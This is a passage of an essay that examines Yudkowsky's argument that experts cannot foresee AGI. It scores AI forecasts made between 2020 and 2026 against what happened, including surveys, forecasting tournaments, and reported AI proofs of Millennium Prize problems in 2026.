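Yudkowsky brings up Rutherford in the fourth step of his argument. He says AI researchers think AGI is distant partly because their daily work is so hard, but their tools keep improving. When he asked on Twitter how old a neural network result had to be before one computer science graduate could reproduce it in a week, the most common answer was five years. Work at the frontier will always feel hard to the people doing it, he argues, so they can't judge from its difficulty how far away AGI is. He compares them with Rutherford, who split atoms laboriously by hand and "called net energy from atomic fission 'moonshine'".

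Rutherford said nothing about fission, which nobody had yet discovered. The slip matters because it wrongly suggests that better tools overturned his prediction. Accelerators improved enormously after 1933, but atomic power came from fission, a different reaction. The episode therefore illustrates the danger of judging a goal by the only known route better than it illustrates Yudkowsky's point about tools.

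### A question for a panel

Yudkowsky suspected that most people who called AGI distant were not basing the forecast on a model of progress. At a conference where a panel of well-known AI researchers mostly agreed that AGI was very far off, he asked them to name the least impressive achievement they were very confident nobody could manage in the next two years. After a silence, one tentatively suggested a robot that could unload a dishwasher without breaking anything. Another, also tentatively, chose Winograd schemas, sentences in which it takes common sense to work out what a pronoun refers to. Programs were getting 50 to 60 percent of these right, and the panellist was confident they would not reach 80 or 90 percent. Within months a paper reported about 70 percent, so the forecast had not been proved wrong when Yudkowsky wrote.

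The question was harder than it sounds because he asked for the *least* impressive impossible thing, which requires knowing the exact limit of what the field could do. Someone may be unable to say how high a particular athlete will jump next year and still be sure that she won't clear four metres. The silence showed that the panel knew little about that limit, but it is weaker evidence that they knew nothing about AGI, which most of them thought was well beyond it.

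His other evidence is a 2016 survey of 352 machine learning researchers by Katja Grace of AI Impacts and her colleagues. They asked some respondents when all occupations would be fully automatable, meaning that machines could do any of them better and more cheaply than human workers. The combined forecast reached a 50 percent chance after 121 years. They asked others when unaided machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and that forecast reached 50 percent after 44 years. Machines that can do every task can presumably do every occupation, so the first date should not be later than the second, but it was 77 years later.

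Yudkowsky concluded that people were saying what sounded respectable about a question they could not answer. But the order of the questions may well explain much of the gap. Before the respondents in that group reached the question about all occupations, they had given dates for four particular jobs and then for a job they expected machines to take over especially late. Anyone trying to be consistent would then put "all occupations" later still. On this explanation, the researchers were not posturing, but their dates are no more reliable, since a few preliminary questions should not move a considered forecast by decades.

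### Objections

Sarah Constantin, who works on applications of AI and thought AGI was probably further off than Yudkowsky did, replied to the essay point by point. She granted that a secret laboratory might already have strong AI without her seeing any sign of it in the literature, but complained that this was not "probabilistic enough". If a breakthrough usually leaves traces, the lack of traces is weak evidence against it. That seems right, though the strength of the evidence depends on how often a project close to AGI would stay quiet. Constantin added that she did not really disagree with the claim about fire alarms.

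Another reader of the essay pointed out that a breakthrough can arrive unexpectedly without anyone having made a mistake. Suppose you roll a twenty-sided die until a 1 comes up. Before every roll, including the last, you should expect to need twenty more on average. Similarly, if each year has a 5 percent chance of bringing the missing insight, a good forecaster would say "twenty years on average" every year until it came. The forecaster should also say that there is a 23 percent chance of its coming within five years (1 − 0.95⁵), so it would be wrong to take "twenty years on average" to mean "not in the next five".

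In a February 2020 article for MIT Technology Review, Oren Etzioni, then head of the Allen Institute for AI, took up the challenge to name some warning signs. He called them canaries, after the birds miners used to detect gas. They included programs that could formulate their own learning problems, fully self-driving cars and AI doctors. He ruled out the Turing test, in which a machine has to pass for human in conversation, because a machine that passed would mean that human-level AI had already arrived. His list is useful because people can check it. But Yudkowsky had also asked for an argument about how much time each sign would leave and what work should wait until it appeared, which is much harder to supply. He had predicted, too, that the next person to draw up a list would name different signs.

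*Roadmap to a Roadmap* (2020) proposes watching instead for the point at which researchers understand the remaining problem well enough for a huge, well-funded effort to finish it. Nuclear physics arguably passed such a point between the discovery of fission and the calculation that a bomb needed only kilograms of uranium-235. If AI had a similar stage, surveys of researchers might detect it, but they would have to do so quickly, because governments that also noticed it would have reason to stop publication of the research, much as physicists did in 1940.

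Grace questioned the fire alarm metaphor in *Beyond fire alarms* (2021). She doubted that embarrassment explains the smoke experiment as well as Yudkowsky supposed, since other people's calm is also a reason to think there is no fire. She also noted that people deal with many dangers without an alarm: evidence builds up, some people speak out, and acting on the evidence gradually becomes less awkward. I would put more weight on this process than on any list of canaries, except that it may be too slow.

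 Gradual persuasion works only if the danger is slower than the persuasion, and nobody knew whether AGI would be.

### Hand-picked examples

Critics can also object that Yudkowsky chose his cases knowing how they ended. Flight and the chain reaction came soon after experts had despaired of them, but physicists have made the opposite mistake with fusion power, repeatedly expecting it within a few decades. Yudkowsky partly anticipated this objection. He says that people also called flight decades away when it *was* decades away, and that they had no way of telling the two situations apart. A few examples are enough to show that insiders can be badly wrong shortly before a breakthrough, but not how often this happens.

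AI Impacts has come closest to a systematic count, though it counted something slightly different, discontinuities. These are jumps in a technology's performance equal to many years of progress at the earlier rate. In an April 2020 update, it reported on 37 technological trends and found ten events that clearly produced a jump of more than a century's progress in at least one of them. The researchers had picked many of the trends because they expected to find jumps there, so such events are probably rarer in technology as a whole.

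Nuclear weapons produced one of the largest jumps in technological progress. The Hiroshima bomb weighed about 4.4 tonnes and released as much energy as some 15,000 tonnes of TNT, or roughly 3,400 times its own weight in TNT, while the best chemical explosives are less than twice as powerful as TNT. AI Impacts estimated that the jump equalled about 7,000 years of progress at the previous rate.

But a jump in performance need not surprise the experts. The George Washington Bridge, another of the ten, nearly doubled the record span for a suspension bridge when it opened in 1931, after four years of construction in plain sight. The atomic bomb did not surprise the physicists who built it either. The discovery of fission had surprised them in the winter of 1938–39, but no explosive had become more powerful at that point. The figure of 7,000 years is therefore strong evidence that the world can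 change suddenly, but it is very little evidence about how well experts foresee such changes.

### How much a dismissal is worth

An invented example shows how the two kinds of error affect what a listener should believe. Suppose that, before hearing from the experts, the listener thinks there is a 10 percent chance that AGI is near. In 1,000 such situations, it would be near in 100 and far in 900. Suppose also that experts dismiss it 60 percent of the time when it is near and 90 percent of the time when it is far. They would dismiss it wrongly 60 times and correctly 810 times, so after a dismissal the chance that AGI is near is 60 in 870, or about 7 percent. The other rows of the table work the same way.

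| What the experts say | How often they say it when AGI is near | How often they say it when AGI is far | Chance that AGI is near, starting from 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| "It is far off" | 60% | 90% | about 7% |
| "It is far off" | 10% | 90% | about 1% |
| "It is near" | 40% | 10% | about 31% |
| "It is near" | 40% | 30% | about 13% |

Missed arrivals like Rutherford's affect the first two rows. A dismissal is very reassuring if experts rarely miss an arrival, but it barely changes the estimate if they often do. False alarms like Simon's affect the last two rows, where an announcement that would otherwise triple the estimate hardly raises it. They also weaken dismissals a little. If experts raise a false alarm 30 percent of the time when AGI is far, they dismiss it only 70 percent of the time. If they dismiss it 60 percent of the time when it is near, as before, a dismissal leaves the chance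 that it is near at about 9 percent. Russell and the sceptics can therefore both be right about the history, and the more often experts make both kinds of error, the less anyone learns from asking them.

Yudkowsky's view that everything looks the same from inside, whether the breakthrough is near or far, is the extreme case. If he is right, experts would dismiss AGI equally often either way, so their dismissal would leave the chance at 10 percent. It would raise the chance only if experts were *more* dismissive when AGI was near, which neither he nor Russell claims. The 10 percent itself has to come from evidence about AI.

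## Forecasts of AI progress from 2020 to 2026 and what happened

Since about 2020, forecasters have made enough predictions about AI progress with numbers and deadlines for others to score their accuracy. These predictions are better evidence than anecdotes about Rutherford or Simon because the forecasters made them before anyone knew the results. Most of the questions concern benchmarks, the standard tests researchers use to compare AI systems, and few concern AGI itself.

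### Scaling laws and a scenario

In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI measured how language models improve as they grow. Such a model learns to predict the next word of a text, and its loss measures how badly it predicts. Kaplan's team found that the loss falls roughly in proportion to C^−0.05, where C is the amount of computing used in training. Ten times the computing therefore cuts the loss by about 11 percent. Anyone who trusted the trend in 2020 could expect bigger models to predict text better, but could not tell from it which skills would appear at a given loss.

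Daniel Kokotajlo, who later worked at OpenAI, tried to predict both AI's skills and their effects. His scenario *What 2026 Looks Like*, posted online in August 2021, described the next five years one at a time. More than a year before ChatGPT came out, he foresaw popular chatbots, $100 million training runs and American limits on chip exports. He also expected AI propaganda and censorship to split the internet into separate political territories, which has not happened on anything like that scale. A well-informed person could evidently foresee much of the period. But plenty of people wrote about the future of AI in 2021, and Kokotajlo's scenario is famous largely because many of its predictions came true, so it is weak evidence of how well experts in general can forecast AI.

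### A contest and two surveys

In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a machine learning researcher at Berkeley, had professional forecasters predict scores on several benchmarks. One was MATH, a set of problems from high school competitions, on which the best model then scored 6.9 percent. The median forecast for June 2022 was 12.7 percent. Google's Minerva, a language model with extra training on mathematical text, scored 50.3 percent, about what the forecasters had predicted for 2025.

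They also predicted 57 percent on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering subjects from law to physics, and the best model reached 67.5 percent. Steinhardt said even these forecasts were higher than his own would have been, although he thought he expected faster progress than most of his colleagues. The forecasters were too optimistic only about how well image classifiers would resist deliberate tampering.

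AI researchers brought forward their forecasts for human-level AI soon afterwards. When Katja Grace and her colleagues repeated their 2016 survey in 2022, the combined forecast still gave unaided machines an even chance of doing every task better and more cheaply than people by about 2060. In autumn 2023, the combined forecast of 2,778 researchers was 2047, thirteen years earlier. Little more than a year had passed between the two surveys, and in that time OpenAI had released ChatGPT and GPT-4.

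The forecast date for automating all occupations also moved, from 2164 to 2116. The new date was still 69 years later than the one for all tasks, so neither date deserves much trust. The shift is more informative than the dates because the questions stayed the same. Researchers who had expected the progress of 2023 would have had little reason to move their forecasts so far, so many were presumably surprised by it.

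### The tournament of 2022

From June to October 2022, 80 experts and 89 superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate forecasts in tournaments, took part in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. They forecast developments in AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics, and tried to persuade one another. The Forecasting Research Institute, which ran the tournament, scored 38 of the questions in September 2025. Experts and superforecasters did about equally well overall, and much better than educated members of the public, but both groups underestimated AI progress.

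| What happened by mid-2025 | Probability from experts | Probability from superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| The best score on MATH | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| The best score on MMLU | 25% | 7.2% |
| The best score on QuaLITY, a test of understanding long texts | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-level performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad | 8.6% | 2.3% |

OpenAI and Google DeepMind both reached the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. The experts' median forecast had been 2030, and the superforecasters' had been 2035.

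A single mistake about the general pace of AI would make all four forecasts wrong, so they should not be counted as separate failures. Both groups expected more progress in climate technology than there was, so they do not seem to have been pessimistic about technology in general. The superforecasters' results are more troubling. They earned that title on geopolitical questions, where predicting little change is often right, and that habit may have hurt their AI forecasts.

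### Forecasts for 2025

People who already expected rapid progress made much more accurate forecasts. Around the start of 2025, 421 people, mostly followers of the website AI Digest, filled in a survey about the year ahead. Half of them thought that by 2030 machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, later compared their median forecasts with the results.

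| Measure | When the survey opened | Median forecast for 2025 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench, open-ended machine learning problems (human experts = 1) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| FrontierMath, very hard mathematics problems | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| SWE-Bench Verified, repairs to real software | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| OSWorld, simple computer tasks | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench, cybersecurity contests | 35% | 62% | 82% |
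| Annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI combined | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming computers or technology as the country's main problem | about 0.4% | 2% | about 0.6% |

The forecasters were almost exactly right about RE-Bench and FrontierMath. Their forecasts were too high for software repair and public concern, and too low for cybersecurity and revenue. OpenAI also raised its rating of the danger that its models could help someone make biological or similar weapons, which the forecasters had given only a 30 percent chance of happening.

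The survey's respondents had an easier task than the tournament's forecasters. They had to look one year ahead instead of three, and during the survey many of them could see the scores of OpenAI's new o3 model, which had already raised the top FrontierMath score to 24 percent. Their success also lends little support to their AGI dates. Epoch AI found that respondents who expected human-level machines by 2030 did slightly worse on the benchmarks than those who expected them later, though the difference could be chance.

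Experts outside this circle kept underestimating progress. The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which the Forecasting Research Institute started in June 2025, regularly surveys more than 300 computer scientists, economists, industry staff and policy researchers, and about 60 superforecasters. In late 2025 the median expert expected the best score on a hard programming test to reach 33 percent by the end of 2030. According to the institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached that score soon after the survey closed. The jump was smaller than it looks, since the test had only 15 problems and 33 percent meant solving five. Earlier models had each solved one problem, but together they had solved three different ones.

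The same thing nearly happened again in spring 2026. LEAP asked experts to forecast the longest software task that AI would be able to finish with 80 percent reliability by the end of the year, measured by the time a human expert needs. Their median forecast was 3.4 hours. Before the survey closed, the research group METR reported 3 hours and 6 minutes for an early version of Anthropic's Mythos model.

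### The Millennium Prize Problems

In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million each for solutions to seven famous problems, and by 2025 mathematicians had solved one. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said in January 2025 that his company and a team of mathematicians were within "a year or year and a half" of solving another, which press reports later identified as the Navier–Stokes problem. That June the Clay Institute's president, Martin Bridson, said AI was still "very far away" from making a serious contribution to solving the problems.

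LEAP surveyed 277 experts between 18 August and 15 September 2025. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Wave 2* (2025) reports that they gave AI a 10 percent chance of solving a Millennium problem, or substantially helping to solve one, by 2027, a 20 percent chance by 2030, and a 60 percent chance by 2040. Their forecasts for 2030 varied widely, with a quarter of the experts putting the chance at 50 percent or more and another quarter at 10 percent or less.

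Panellists with high forecasts often cited Hassabis and pointed out that computers can check proofs. Those with low forecasts tended to ignore or dismiss him, and one cited Bridson. Many thought the problems needed new concepts that current AI could not produce. One specialist wrote that AI "can apply known techniques and get novel results", but only results that leading mathematicians would find very easy.

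Many forecasts were also low because the Clay Mathematics Institute is slow to recognise solutions. It requires publication, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance by mathematicians. This took more than seven years for the Poincaré conjecture, the only one of the problems solved so far. In Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, Dan Mayland, a superforecaster who helps to run LEAP, explains that for this reason he gave a probability of only 2 percent for 2027, but 40 percent for 2030 and 80 percent for 2040. His forecast depended most on how seriously he decided to take Hassabis.

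In February 2026, a challenge called First Proof gave people a week to have AI solve ten research-level questions chosen to be absent from its training data. The models solved more than half, with varying amounts of human help, according to Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026). But before the autumn, the subtitle of Scientific American's *The million-dollar race to ‘blow up’ math’s hardest equations* said that new results "challenge AI's promise" on fluid equations and suggested "a more human path forward".

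On 8 September OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem. The equations describe how fluids move, and the question was whether a flow that starts smoothly can reach unlimited speed in a finite time. The proof shows that it can, under a smooth outside force, by constructing a vortex that spirals inward, stretches and speeds up. *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) describes how OpenAI's researchers set groups of AI agents to work on all the open Millennium problems on 1 September, after hearing a rumour that someone had solved two of them. About 100 agents first solved a related problem in which the fluid has no viscosity, so the researchers moved more agents to Navier–Stokes and passed useful ideas between groups. The successful group, of about 10,000 agents, had a proof 88 hours after the start, and checking it by computer took another 17 hours.

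The rumour concerned the mathematicians Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge, who had spent nearly a year on closely related problems with the help of AI. Buckmaster said OpenAI had taken up their method after learning of their progress. OpenAI denied seeing their work, though Scientific American reported that OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof followed a similar method. People at OpenAI had hardly more notice of the result than the public. The model had been in training only since 28 August, and The Pioneer's *OpenAI says its AI has solved the Navier-Stokes Millennium Prize problem* (2026) quotes the researcher Noam Brown as saying of the open Millennium problems, "We didn't expect it to solve any." This case fits Yudkowsky's claim that even insiders may not feel close to success.

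A proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed, followed on 20 November. Alpöge, who works at Anthropic, produced it with the company's model Claude and released it as 17 million lines of code in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, reports that independent mathematicians confirmed the proof the next day with several checking programs. Simon had predicted that a machine would find an important theorem by 1967. The Clay Mathematics Institute wrote in its *Millennium Prize Problems Update* (2026) of 4 December that a new era of mathematics had come "so suddenly".

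The panel's 10 percent forecast for 2027 may not have been a mistake. On Mayland's reading of the rules, the institute cannot recognise a proof published in September 2026 before September 2028, so the correct answer for 2027 will be no. The forecast for 2030 is a better test. To qualify by the end of that year, a proof had to appear by the end of 2028, a little over three years after the survey. A 20 percent chance spread evenly over that time is about 7 percent a year. For panellists who overlooked the waiting period, 20 percent by 2030 meant about 4 percent a year. The first proof appeared less than a year after the survey. Events with a 4 to 7 percent chance do happen, so this one alone would prove little, but the forecast repeats the error of the 2022 tournament.

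Bridson's remark, made fifteen months before the proof, failed to anticipate it. Hassabis did give a public expert warning, though he was off by about two months on the date and wrong about which company would succeed. He also had a company to promote, which made his warning harder for listeners to judge.

Mathematics suits AI unusually well because a computer can check a proof without human judgement. Most intellectual work can't be checked this way, so unexpected AI progress in mathematics is weaker evidence that AGI is near than the fame of these problems suggests.

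### Warnings by the end of 2026

In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside risks such as pandemics and nuclear war. The signatories included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most cited AI researchers, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. They gave no date, so the statement was a warning that AI could be dangerous, but not an expert warning that AGI was near.

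*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that the heads of the AI laboratories predicted human-level or superhuman AI between 2026 and 2029. But the panel's average expert gave a 23 percent chance to the scenario closest to those predictions happening by 2030, and 28 percent to one in which AI hardly improved. After the Navier–Stokes proof, OpenAI wrote that "we are now in the next period of AI progress" and that its goals might require "more deliberate choices about the pace".

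Sceptics can point to the leaders' own false alarms. By September 2026, the website AI Forecast Ledger had settled five well-known AI predictions and marked four as missed. Elon Musk had expected AI smarter than any human by the end of 2025, and Dario Amodei of Anthropic had expected AI to write 90 percent of code that year. The site picks the most publicised predictions, which probably makes the record look worse than a fair sample would. Epoch AI quotes a subtler objection from the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, who says that models become impressive as fast as people with short timelines predict, but useful only as fast as people with long timelines predict. The revenue figures for 2025 count against his claim about usefulness.

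LEAP's most recent forecast of when AGI will arrive comes from its survey of 20 April to 11 May 2026. The question defined AGI as a commercially available system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional, by 2025 standards, on at least 90 percent of the economically useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation. The system must also cost at most five times as much as human labour. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports that the median expert gave an 80 percent chance that most of the panel will agree such a system exists before 2100. If that happens, the experts' median year is 2050, with a 25 percent chance by 2039, and the superforecasters' median year is 2047.

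Multiplying by 80 percent to account for that condition leaves about a 40 percent chance by 2050 and 20 percent by 2039, and moves the year with an even chance to the late 2050s. These figures are rough because medians of separate answers do not combine exactly. However, a system might have the required abilities for some time before it became cheap enough and most of the panel agreed that it qualified.

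The panel's next two surveys dealt with AI's risks and benefits, so the 2050 date for AGI still reflects what experts thought four months before the Navier–Stokes proof. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports that the median expert in the risk survey gave a 62 percent chance that by the end of 2050 an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion of damage.

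Yudkowsky argued that only a running AGI would make it common knowledge that the time to act had come, and nothing has done so yet. Worrying about AI in public is much less embarrassing than in 2017, and the 2023 statement probably helped. But company leaders say AGI is a few years away while a panel says decades, and there are reasons to distrust both.

Even when an expert had named a sign in advance, its appearance did not settle the matter. Before the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, the MIT number theorist Andrew Sutherland told Scientific American that an AI able to prove it "is not one I'd want to meet", and that mathematicians' jobs would then be the least of our problems. Four days after Alpöge's announcement, Williams asked whether the proof was a "coal mine canary for dangerously advanced AI".
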